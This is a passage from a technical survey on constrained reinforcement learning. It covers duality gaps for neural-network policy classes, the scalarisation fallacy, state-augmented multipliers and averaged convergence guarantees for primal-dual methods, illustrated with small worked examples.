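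*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) repeats the error. It states the theorem for safety constraints with the same ε/(1 − γ), and its proof is missing the same factor. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* cites the 2019 result and also uses ε/(1 − γ). This constant would be right if the value of a policy were its return multiplied by 1 − γ, but it is wrong for both Paternain papers because they define the value as the plain discounted sum.

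Replacing ε/(1 − γ) by ε/(1 − γ)² throughout, including in the tightened limit, repairs the theorem. D_θ still approaches P⋆ as ε goes to 0, but the network has to be far more accurate. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, rewards and costs are between 0 and 1, and some policy meets the limit with a slack of 5. With ε = 0.01, the corrected theorem tightens the limit by 100, so no policy can meet it and the theorem gives no guarantee. With ε = 0.0001, it tightens the limit by 1, which leaves a slack of 4. The multiplier bound from the previous section then gives λ_ε ≤ 100/4 = 25, and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most (1 + 25) × 1 = 26, out of a maximum return of 100.

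### The dual value of a restricted class is the value of its best mixture

Theorem 2 relates D_θ to P⋆, but someone training a network also needs to know how D_θ relates to P_θ. That relation involves mixtures of network policies.

The return of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' returns, and the same holds for cost. Its Lagrangian value is therefore also a weighted average, which cannot exceed the value of the best member. So allowing mixtures leaves the dual function unchanged at every λ. It does change the problem, because any two mixtures combine into another mixture. The perturbation function over mixtures is therefore concave, and if some mixture meets every constraint with slack, there is no gap. Together these facts give

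D_θ = the best return of any compliant mixture of network policies

The duality gap D_θ − P_θ is exactly what an operator would gain by being allowed to mix.

This explains why, in the two-action example with only the policies p = 0 and p = 1, D_θ stays at 0.4 while P_θ drops to 0. The Lagrangian is linear in p, so it always attains its maximum at an endpoint, and removing the policies in between doesn't change the dual function. The gap of 0.4 is the return of the mixture that draws "always A" in 40% of episodes.

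The gap can also appear when the policies are stochastic and vary smoothly with a parameter. In the corridor from the previous section, going forward through both rooms brings a discounted reward of 0.9. Suppose that going forward from room 1 costs 1 and that expected cost may be at most 0.4. A network that cannot tell the two rooms apart goes forward with the same probability q in both, so its cost is q and its return is 0.9q². The best choice within the cost limit is q = 0.4, with a return of 0.144.

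The dual value is much higher, at 0.36. For any λ, 0.9q² − λ(q − 0.4) is largest at q = 0 or q = 1, so the dual function is max(0.9 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ, which is smallest at λ = 0.9. A mixture that always goes forward in 40% of episodes and always leaves in the others also earns 0.36. So does a policy that can tell the rooms apart and goes forward with probability 0.4 in room 1 and always in room 2. Here D_θ equals P⋆, so the loss as measured in Theorem 2 is zero, but the network's best compliant policy earns only 40% of P⋆.

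Several methods use mixtures for this reason. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) adds all mixtures to the policy class before applying duality, and the enlarged problem has a solution at least as good as the original one. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) does the same for the worst-case constraints of the previous section. In control problems that limit the probability of ever leaving a safe set, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) finds that a gap can open if the controller must be deterministic and choose its action from the current state alone, and that mixtures close this gap.

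### A finite dual value does not mean that a compliant policy exists

Mixing can also hide the fact that no policy in the class meets the constraints. In the two-action example, let the expected cost have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and again allow only p = 0 and p = 1. The first policy breaks the lower limit and the second breaks the upper one. With multiplier λ₁ on the upper limit and λ₂ on the lower one, the dual function is

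max(0, 1 − λ₁ + λ₂) + 0.6λ₁ − 0.4λ₂

The dual function's lowest value is 0.6, at λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. This is the return of the mixture that draws "always A" in 60% of episodes. It is also P⋆, the return of the single policy p = 0.6, which is not in the policy class.

D_θ can be finite even when the network problem has no compliant policy, as this example shows, although Paternain and colleagues remark that it is then minus infinity. Their remark is true for a single cost limit if every policy in the class exceeds it by some minimum amount, because raising λ then lowers the dual function without end, but it is false in general with two constraints. The theorem still holds, since D_θ ≤ P⋆ regardless, and in the infeasible case the paper's own argument makes λ_ε infinite, so the lower bound is empty. In practice, though, an engineer who watched only the dual value would see it settle at 0.6,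 with no sign that every available policy breaks one of the limits.

### Which policy classes are rich enough?

Paternain and colleagues argue that adding parameters can make ε arbitrarily small, citing approximation theorems for neural networks and similar function classes. Applied papers repeat this argument. For example, *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025), which trains several agents with a Lagrangian method, concludes that its duality gap is approximately zero because deep networks can model any policy to within a stated accuracy.

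Uniform approximation theorems cover continuous functions, but the definition covers every policy, including discontinuous ones. Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1, and a policy always chooses A to the left of 0.5 and B from there on. The action probabilities of an ordinary network change continuously with its input, so close to 0.5 they are off by at least one half on one side or the other. Because the definition takes the maximum over all states, the distance is at least 1 however large the network is, and such a network is not ε-universal for any ε below 1.

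The proof needs only a weaker condition. Lemma 1 uses only the error averaged over the states that the original policy visits, so a network can be wrong in a narrow band around 0.5 and still have a small average error if the agent is rarely in that band. The theorem also needs good approximations only of the policies that maximise the Lagrangian. Weakening the assumption in these two ways would bring it closer to what networks can do, but ε would then depend on the task and be hard to measure.

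Paternain and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with continuous actions. Most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every distribution over actions. For example, a robot that should pass an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right the other half needs a distribution with two narrow peaks. A single Gaussian can match one peak, which leaves it at a distance of about 1 from the target, or spread over both, which makes the robot steer into the obstacle. If the variance is also fixed, the Gaussian's distance from a much narrower target is close to 2, the maximum.

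In the safe-policies paper, Paternain and colleagues test a policy of this kind, a Gaussian with a fixed variance of 0.5 in each direction. They train an agent to reach a goal in a ten-by-ten square with five obstacles, and require a safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle. After about 10,000 of the 40,000 iterations, the mean safety over 500 evaluations reaches the required level for every obstacle, and it later finishes above it. So the method can succeed where the theorem guarantees nothing, but one navigation task does not show how often it will.

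*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) considers non-atomic problems, in which no single state ever has positive probability. In these problems, deterministic policies can reach every pair of return and utility that any policy can. These pairs form a convex set, so the duality gap is zero even when only deterministic policies are allowed.

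A deterministic policy can match a stochastic one because the state can supply the randomness. Suppose each episode of the two-action example starts with a state drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which has no effect on reward or cost. The rule "choose A if the state is below 0.4" is deterministic and has expected reward and cost 0.4, like the best stochastic policy. This result covers the class of all deterministic policies, but a particular network must still be able to represent the required rule.

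Paternain and colleagues also tested less expressive policy classes in the two-bridge grid world from the first section. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step outside it, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The policy is a table of action probabilities, which they made coarser by grouping neighbouring cells and using the same probabilities for every cell in a group. The measured duality gap grew as the groups became larger. With the largest groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

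This agrees with the direction of Theorem 2 but does not test the size of the bound. Grouping cells can also harm the agent by lowering the best return even for mixtures, and by opening a gap between mixtures and single policies, as in the corridor. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

### Training also has to find the best network policy

Computing D_θ(λ) requires the network policy with the highest Lagrangian value, but gradient-based training may stop at a local maximum. Paternain and colleagues therefore assume that, for every multiplier, training ends within a fixed δ of the highest value. This is a strong assumption because the penalty term grows with λ. An algorithm that is always off by a fixed percentage makes a larger absolute error when λ is larger, so a single δ cannot cover all multipliers.

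Theorem 3 gives the result for the whole training loop. With step size η and a chosen accuracy α, the multiplier takes at most

K ≤ (λ₀ − λ_θ)² / (2ηα)

updates to reach a point where the dual function lies between two bounds:

P⋆ − (B₀ + λ_ε B) · ε/(1 − γ) ≤ D_θ(λ_K) ≤ P⋆ + ηG/2 + δ + α

Here λ_θ is the optimal multiplier for the network class, and G is a bound on the squared constraint violation. The lower bound comes from Theorem 2 and needs the same correction, with (1 − γ)² in place of 1 − γ. A smaller step size reduces the term ηG/2 but increases K. Training the multiplier longer reduces neither ε nor δ.

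The theorem is about the value of the dual function, not the policy. In the two-action example with λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.5, the violation is at most 0.6 in size, so G = 0.36 and ηG/2 = 0.09. For α = 0.1 and exact training, the theorem guarantees that the dual function falls to 0.4 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.59 or below within 10 updates. It takes three updates, as the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the dual function falls from 1 to 0.82, 0.64 and 0.46. But the best policy for λ = 0.9 is still to choose A every time, which has cost 1 against a limit of 0.4.

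### Bounds on the gap within the network class

*Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019), like Theorem 2, bounds the distance between the unrestricted optimum and the network's dual value. It does not address the size of the network problem's own duality gap, D_θ − P_θ, which it calls a nontrivial problem.

In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) bound the duality gap for language models. They train models to translate questions into SQL database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result, and each constraint requires 95% of responses to have some property, such as the right format or a query that runs. The objective also includes a penalty with weight β for drifting from a reference model, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

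Their policy class has a parametrisation gap ν: for any policy there are weights whose output distribution is within ν of it, in the same distance as before, and whose KL penalty is also within ν. If the reward and constraint values are at most B in magnitude, and some setting of the weights meets each constraint with a slack greater than Bν, then

0 ≤ D_θ − P_θ ≤ (β + B + B‖λ_ν‖₁) · ν

where ‖λ_ν‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for constraints tightened by Bν.

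Unlike the proof of Theorem 2, this proof also requires finding a network policy that meets the constraints. The tightened problem is first solved over all distributions, where the objective is concave and the gap is zero, and the solution is then replaced by the nearest network policy. This replacement can lose at most Bν on each constraint, which the tightening already allows for, so the network policy meets the original constraints and its return is a lower bound on P_θ.

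The same step works in a constrained MDP. If the corrected Theorem 2 applies and some policy meets the tightened limit, then P_θ is also at least P⋆ − (B₀ + λ_ε B)ε/(1 − γ)². Under these conditions, large gaps like those in the deterministic class and the corridor can occur only when the network is not ε-universal for any small ε.

The assumptions in *ConstrainedSQL* are demanding. As printed, the condition on ν lets the suitable weights differ from one prompt to the next, but the proof needs one set of weights that works for all prompts. For a constraint that requires 95% of responses to have a property, the slack condition also requires ν to be below 0.05, because the slack can never exceed 5 percentage points and B is 1.

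That is a limit on the error for an entire response. The bound has no factor 1/(1 − γ) because the theorem treats a response as a single action. But a language model writes a response token by token, and the errors can add up. For a response of 300 tokens, the length one of the constraints specifies, an error of 0.001 per token could add up to 0.3. Keeping the total below 0.05 in the worst case would require an error below 0.00017 per token. Chen and colleagues do not estimate ν. Their experiments report how many queries were correct and how the constraints developed during training, so they don't show how large the gap is.

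Other results for language models avoid the network by working with all distributions over responses. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves a zero gap in that setting if some policy meets every constraint strictly, and gives an explicit formula for the dual function. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on the reward loss and constraint violation of a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The paper leaves parametrised policies to future work because they can make the constrained problem non-convex.

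Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further and say that the non-convexity of neural networks prevents strong duality and weakens guarantees of both feasibility and optimality. Ribeiro also co-authored the 2019 theorem that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a parametrised policy. The two positions are compatible, since the gap can be positive for every network and still shrink as networks become more flexible. But Hounie and colleagues do not rely on the gap being small. They fine-tune language models with a constraint on each training example, using an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to close the gap in non-convex problems. It outperformed the standard Lagrangian in their experiments.

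## Does the right multiplier give the right policy?

The right multiplier, λ⋆, is not enough by itself to give the right policy. A zero duality gap gives the best return within the limit, P⋆, but not a policy that achieves it. A policy that is optimal for the reward r − λ⋆c may still break the limit, or meet it and earn far less than P⋆. This can happen even when every policy is available, so the problem is separate from neural network approximation error.

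### Every optimal policy is a maximiser, but not every maximiser is optimal

Let π⋆ be an optimal policy for a problem with zero gap. It meets the limit, so its score L(π⋆, λ⋆) is at least R(π⋆) = P⋆, as in the proof of weak duality. No policy scores more than D(λ⋆), which also equals P⋆. The score of π⋆ is therefore exactly P⋆, and π⋆ maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove this and point out that the converse fails. If some other policy π reaches the same maximum, all that follows is

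R(π) = P⋆ + λ⋆ (C(π) − b)

Suppose λ⋆ is positive, and consider the policies that maximise expected return under the reward r − λ⋆c. A maximiser whose cost is above b has a return under r above P⋆ but violates the constraint, and one whose cost is below b has a return under r below P⋆. Only maximisers with a cost of exactly b are optimal, and the reward r − λ⋆c does not distinguish them from the other maximisers.

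In the two-action example, λ⋆ is 1, and at λ = 1 the penalised rewards of A and B are both 0. Every p from 0 to 1 therefore gives a Lagrangian value of 0.4, including "always A", which has cost 1, and "always B", which has reward 0. A more precise estimate of the multiplier does not help, since the only maximiser is p = 1 at λ = 0.99 and p = 0 at λ = 1.01.

If there is only one maximiser at λ⋆, it must be the optimal policy. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that, for controllers that minimise a cost, the minimisers all share the optimal value but some may be infeasible. For its own class of problems, the paper proves under an extra assumption that the controller found by dual ascent is feasible whenever the optimal multiplier is finite.

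### The scalarisation fallacy

Several policies often tie as maximisers of r − λ⋆c. For any fixed multiplier λ, maximising r − λc means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but many constrained problems have only stochastic optimal policies. In those problems, the maximisers at λ⋆ must include both a deterministic policy and the stochastic optimum. They also include infinitely many others, because averaging the occupancy measures of two maximisers gives the occupancy measure of a third.

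In the two-state example of Ding and colleagues, with γ = 1/4 and 7/9 of episodes starting on the left, the unique best policy that meets the constraint moves right with probability 1/2 and has a return of 8/9. The optimal multiplier is λ⋆ = 2. For any λ below 2, the best response is to always move right, which breaks the constraint. For any λ above 2, the best response is to never move right, which meets the constraint but returns only 8/27, a third of the optimum. At λ = 2, every probability of moving right gives the same Lagrangian value.

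The optimal multiplier λ⋆ gives the right exchange rate between reward and cost, but merging them at that rate and running a standard algorithm may not solve the constrained problem, because the algorithm may return any of the policies that tie for the best merged reward. The mistaken belief that λ⋆ turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one is known as the scalarisation fallacy. The name comes from Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), in which he asked whether constrained problems fit Rich Sutton's hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

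Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still randomise evenly, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit any other strategy of hers. In the two-action example, the multiplier plays Bob's role. The policy p = 0.7 scores 0.4 at λ = 1 but only 0.1 at λ = 2, and p = 0.2 scores 0.2 at λ = 0, whereas p = 0.4 scores 0.4 at every λ.

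An optimal policy usually needs little randomness. Szepesvári, citing Altman's book, notes that if a finite problem with n constraints has a solution, it has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. Designers may still want a deterministic policy, since randomised decisions are harder to reproduce and explain. But Eugene Feinberg showed, in a result Szepesvári presents, that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

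The proof turns a graph with N vertices into a decision process with one state per vertex, where the agent earns 1 each time it leaves the starting vertex. A deterministic policy that revisits the starting vertex every m steps has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints that force this return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ) therefore force the agent to visit every vertex exactly once before it starts again, and finding such a tour is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. If the agent may randomise, checking whether any policy meets the constraints is a linear feasibility problem.

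Later papers adopted Szepesvári's term. Ding and colleagues use it to argue that dual descent can return a suboptimal deterministic policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) adds an exception for limits close to the highest or lowest achievable value, where one reward dominates and a fixed combination works well. For example, in the two-action problem with a limit of 0, any multiplier above 1 gives the correct policy, "always B". *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that no stationary reward function can express the class of convex problems, which includes constrained MDPs. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a way around this, a single reward signal that changes over time, which a moving multiplier provides.

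### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-constraint task in which an agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. The goal is to spend as much time as possible in R₀ while spending at least a third of the time in each of R₁ and R₂. There is no discounting, so only long-run shares of time matter.

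R₁ and R₂ take up at least two thirds of the time, so R₀ can get at most one third. An agent that picks each available move with probability 1/2 spends a third of its time in each place, so the best value is P⋆ = 1/3.

With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ on the two requirements, a step in R₀ is worth 1, a step in R₁ is worth λ₁ and a step in R₂ is worth λ₂, less a constant that does not affect the choice. The best behaviour depends on which of these is largest:

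| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Share of time in R₀, R₁, R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ larger | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Both below 1, λ₂ larger | Alternate between R₀ and R₂ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Any achievable shares |

The remaining cases are ties. If the multipliers are equal and below 1, the agent still spends half its time in R₀, which leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂. If they are equal and above 1, it never returns to R₀. If one multiplier is 1 and the other is smaller, it never visits the region with the smaller multiplier. So the optimal policy is a maximiser only at λ = (1, 1), where every other policy is also a maximiser.

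The dual function equals 1/3 at that point, which confirms that the gap is zero. But knowing λ⋆ = (1, 1) doesn't determine which policy to use, because all three places are worth the same under these multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that finding an optimal policy among the maximisers can be as hard as the original problem.

### Keeping the multiplier running after deployment

An agent with some memory can also meet both requirements without randomising, for example by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, which spends a third of the time in each place. State augmentation, proposed by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, supplies this memory by making the multiplier part of the state.

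Training produces one policy π(s, λ) that takes the state and the multiplier as inputs. The algorithm samples many values of λ and trains the policy on the reward combined with each one. The multiplier does not follow any update rule at this stage, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used.

After deployment, the policy's weights stay fixed but the multiplier keeps changing, starting from 0. The agent acts for an epoch with a fixed number of steps, measures how much it exceeded or fell short of each requirement on average, and updates the multiplier by the same rule as in the training loop, so a shortfall raises it and a surplus lowers it.

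In the two-action example with η = 0.5, choosing A raises the multiplier by 0.3 and choosing B lowers it by 0.2. A perfectly trained agent picks A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above 1. If it also picks B in a tie, the first nine episodes are:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Action | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | A |

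After episode 9 the multiplier is back at 1.2, and episodes 5 to 9 repeat forever. Each five-episode cycle contains two As, so the average cost is exactly 0.4, although the agent never randomises.

The multiplier here equals η times the amount by which the total cost so far exceeds the cumulative allowance. It never goes above 1.2, so the excess never goes above 2.4, and after 240 episodes the average cost is at most 0.01 over the limit. The excess comes from the first four episodes. An agent that started with λ = 1.2 would never go over its cumulative allowance.

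### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues extends this reasoning to general problems. It has two conclusions. With probability one, the long-run average of every constrained utility is at least its required value. The expected long-run average of the main reward is at least P⋆ − ηB²/2. The theorem assumes that:

- Slater's condition holds
- no utility differs from its required value by more than B at any step
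- the average over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average
- the agent always follows a policy that exactly maximises the Lagrangian for the current multiplier, which a trained network does only approximately

The feasibility part holds because the multipliers cannot grow without limit. If a requirement went unmet by some fixed amount in the long run, its multiplier would grow forever. But Slater's condition makes the dual function large when the multipliers are large, so the updates, which are descent steps on that function, shrink large multipliers on average.

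For the reward part, let gₖ be the vector of amounts by which the utilities in epoch k exceed their requirements. One update changes the squared length of λ by at most η²B² − 2ηλₖ·gₖ. Since the squared length cannot be negative, the long-run average of λₖ·gₖ is at most ηB²/2. The policy in each epoch maximises the Lagrangian, so its expected reward plus λₖ·gₖ equals the dual function at λₖ, which is at least P⋆. The long-run average of the expected reward is therefore at least P⋆ − ηB²/2.

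This argument needs B to bound the length of the vector gₖ. If B bounds each entry separately, as the theorem's assumption is worded, the loss with m constraints can be up to ηmB²/2. In the monitoring problem the squared length is at most 5/9, so with η = 0.5 the guaranteed share of time in R₀ is about 0.19, while the optimum is 0.33. A smaller η tightens the bound but makes the multiplier slower to respond.

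The reward bound uses only weak duality, so the same steps work for a network class with a positive duality gap. They show that switching earns at least D_θ − ηB²/2, which is close to the value of the best mixture. In the corridor example, switching would let a network that cannot distinguish the two rooms earn 0.36 instead of 0.144.

### The experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the augmented agent on the monitoring problem for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps, with η = 0.5. In R₁, the probability of staying jumped from 0 to 1 as soon as λ₁ passed 1, in epoch 989. The agent did not spend the required third of its time in R₁ in any of the displayed epochs, but its average over all epochs was one third.

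The comparison method was a primal-dual method that takes one gradient step on the policy per round, run for 400,000 rounds of 10 steps. It also met the requirement on average while its policy switched back and forth, but it switched much later. The multiplier passed 1 around round 382,000, but the policy didn't change until around round 390,000, because the method had to relearn the best response each time, whereas the augmented policy already had a response for every multiplier.

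The delay makes temporary violations larger, but comparing the two runs does not measure how much larger, because the primal-dual run used a multiplier step of 0.0025, 200 times smaller than the augmented run's. If the multiplier starts at zero and never hits the floor, it equals 1 when the agent is 20 steps short of its quota in the augmented run and 4,000 steps short in the primal-dual run. Much of the difference in violations would therefore appear even if the primal-dual policy switched instantly.

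A larger experiment used a ten-by-ten square with four regions, which the agent had to occupy for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. Training took a million iterations of policy gradient. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps each, every run met all four requirements. The task had no main reward, so the experiment tests only the feasibility half of the theorem. The requirements also left half of the agent's time free. But the method worked even though the epochs were only one step long, which makes the assumption of unbiased estimates implausible.

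The paper's Theorem 3 relaxes that assumption. It requires epochs to be long enough to make the bias small and the dual function to grow fast enough away from its minimum. Feasibility still holds, but the bias adds a term that weakens the reward bound.

### A guarantee for a trajectory, not for a policy

Theorem 1 covers the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces while the multiplier keeps updating, but not π(s, λ) for any fixed λ. Freezing the multiplier in the two-action example would give "always A" or "always B", and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that one cannot stop the updates and claim to have a nearly optimal policy. Averaging the policies from the run would recover an optimal one, but with neural networks this has the same storage problem as the mixture policy.

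"With probability one" refers to the long-run average of an infinite run, so any finite stretch can exceed the limit. Sootla and colleagues also question whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint almost surely.

The agent also has to measure its constraints for as long as it operates. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) raises this problem for a related method that adds the rewards collected so far to the state. It discusses using a learned model of the expected rewards when the real ones are unavailable. If the multiplier update used such a model, the guarantee would apply to the model's estimates, so the true average cost could exceed the limit if the model underestimated it.

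### Later work on state augmentation

Much of the follow-up work is in wireless networks, where operators can measure performance continuously. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains one policy for many network layouts and multipliers, and updates only the multipliers online. *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (2025) applies the idea to coexisting networks and argues that fixed multipliers may fail when conditions change.

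*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026), on open radio access networks, compares what earlier methods do after training. AC-CORD discards the multiplier, while CCPO gives the policy a cost threshold as input but does not correct it from measurements. The paper also notes that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not specify which multipliers to sample in training, which matters because a neural network is unlikely to respond well to multipliers far outside its training range.

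The required values enter the training reward only as a constant, so they do not change the best policy for a given multiplier. An operator can therefore change a requirement after deployment without retraining. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) applies this to large groups of agents that share a constraint. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier and averages it with its neighbours' copies. The bound on the constraint violation shrinks with more rounds of averaging, a better-connected network, a smaller multiplier step or a more expressive policy class. With the fixed step size used in the experiments, the multiplier stays near its optimum but does not converge to it.

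Other methods augment the state with a running total of the constraint signal instead of a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues track the remaining safety budget and, in the idealised version, give a reward of minus infinity once it runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks a similar total but adjusts the reward at each step by the change in a potential function of that total. The slope of the potential acts like a multiplier with a fixed bound, which keeps the rewards finite. The paper uses this to bound both the reward lost during learning and the constraint violation. Its method aims to satisfy the constraint on average, whereas the infinite penalty aims to prevent violations in every episode.

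## What do the convergence theorems prove, and why does the last policy fall outside them?

The convergence theorems for standard primal-dual methods prove that reward and cost approach their targets when averaged over all rounds of training. They give no useful bound on the cost of any single policy, including the last one. In small problems where every step can be worked out by hand, the average converges while the current policy keeps alternating between too costly and too cautious, so the limitation lies in the methods as well as the proofs.

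### How a bounded multiplier bounds the average violation

The simplest averaged guarantee follows from the multiplier update alone. Each round adds η (C(πₖ₊₁) − b) to the multiplier and then raises the result to zero if it is negative, so

η (C(πₖ₊₁) − b) ≤ λₖ₊₁ − λₖ

Adding this up over K rounds cancels every multiplier except the first and the last. With λ₀ = 0, dividing by ηK gives

(1/K) Σ (C(πₖ) − b) ≤ λ_K / (ηK)

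If the multiplier stays below a fixed number, the average violation therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. The average violation still goes to zero if the multiplier grows, as long as it grows more slowly than K. When each policy maximises the Lagrangian, Slater's condition keeps the multiplier bounded, as the previous section explained.

The derivation guarantees nothing about the quality of any individual policy. The terms in the sum can be positive or negative, so slack in one round offsets a violation in another. In the two-action run of the previous section, every policy was either 0.6 over the limit or 0.4 under it.

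The derivation also fails if the algorithm caps the multiplier, as many do. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, further violations no longer raise it, so it no longer records the total violation. In the two-action example, a cap of 0.5 is too low, and the average violation stays at 0.6 even though λ_K/(ηK) is at most 0.5/(ηK), which goes to zero as K grows. Proofs for capped methods need a different argument and a large enough cap.

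### The natural policy gradient theorem

The best-known result of this kind concerns the natural policy gradient primal-dual method, or NPG-PD, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020 and analysed further in their 2023 paper. A natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient so that the size of a step reflects the change in action probabilities and not the change in parameters. For a policy stored as a table, with one adjustable score (a logit) for each state-action pair, the update is

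πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) · exp( η₁ Aₜ(s, a) / (1 − γ) )

The advantage Aₜ(s, a) is how much more penalised reward r − λₜc the agent collects by taking action a in state s and then following πₜ than by following πₜ from the start. Actions with a positive advantage gain probability. In the same round, the multiplier takes an ordinary gradient step of size η₂ and stays between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the slack from Slater's condition.

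Each policy update raises, or at least does not lower, the reward minus λₜ times the cost. An update can still lower the reward or raise the cost, so even with exact gradients, neither has to move steadily towards its target.

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, with η₁ = 2 log|A| for |A| actions and η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, Ding and colleagues prove that after T rounds

(1/T) Σ (P⋆ − R(πₜ)) ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

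[ (1/T) Σ (C(πₜ) − b) ]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To halve either bound, training has to run four times as long. The bounds do not grow with the number of states or actions, which is unusual. For the plain policy gradient version, the same paper proves only a rate of 1/T^(1/4), with a factor equal to the number of states times the number of actions. That result also requires the starting policy to earn at least P⋆, and such a policy usually breaks the limit.

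The constants in the bound are large for long horizons. The theorem guarantees an average shortfall below 1% of the maximum return only after 49 million rounds for γ = 0.9 and 4.9 billion for γ = 0.99. These are worst-case figures, so training may need fewer rounds. When the algorithm has to estimate values from simulated episodes, the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁴, down from 1/ε⁶ in the 2020 analysis.

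### What exactly is averaged

The theorem is about the average return and average cost of the T policies. The proof combines two bounds on regret, the total amount by which a sequence of choices falls short of one fixed choice made in hindsight.

1. The policies πₜ lose little, on average, against the optimal policy π⋆ when both receive the penalised reward of each round.
2. The multipliers λₜ lose little, on average, against any fixed multiplier λ between 0 and the cap.

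Adding the two bounds gives, for every such λ,

(1/T) Σ (P⋆ − R(πₜ)) + λ · (1/T) Σ (C(πₜ) − b) ≤ δ

Some terms of δ grow with η₂ and others with 1/(η₂T), so a step size η₂ proportional to 1/√T balances them. This step size depends on T, so the designer has to fix the number of rounds in advance. Setting λ to the cap if the average violation is positive, and to 0 otherwise, bounds the sum of the shortfall and the cap times the violation.

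The shadow-price argument that splits that bound into separate bounds applies to a single policy, but the quantities here are averages over many policies. Ding and colleagues therefore average the policies' occupancy measures. This gives a stationary policy π′ whose return and cost equal the averages, so the argument applies to π′. The algorithm never computes π′, which is not one of the policies from training and whose logits are not the average of theirs.

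So the same numbers apply to the average performance over the training rounds, the mixture that draws one of the T policies for each episode, and the single policy π′, but not to the last policy, π_T.

Ding and colleagues show that training against a slightly stricter limit brings the average violation down to zero, with a shortfall in reward of the same order as the accuracy ε. Some of the policies may still break the original limit by a wide margin, because slack in other policies cancels their violations in the average.

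### Error cancellation

Ding and colleagues bound the positive part of the average violation, so policies that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset policies that violate it. A stricter measure takes the positive part of each policy's violation before averaging, which prevents this offsetting.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study this difference for an agent that learns in an unknown environment and may break the limit while it does so. They call the netting of violations against slack error cancellation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have zero regret in the signed sense and be unsafe in every second episode. The two-action example shows how. Let the agent alternate between p = 0.8 and p = 0:

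| | Episodes with p = 0.8 | Episodes with p = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost minus limit | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| P⋆ minus reward | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Positive part of the violation | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positive part of the shortfall | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

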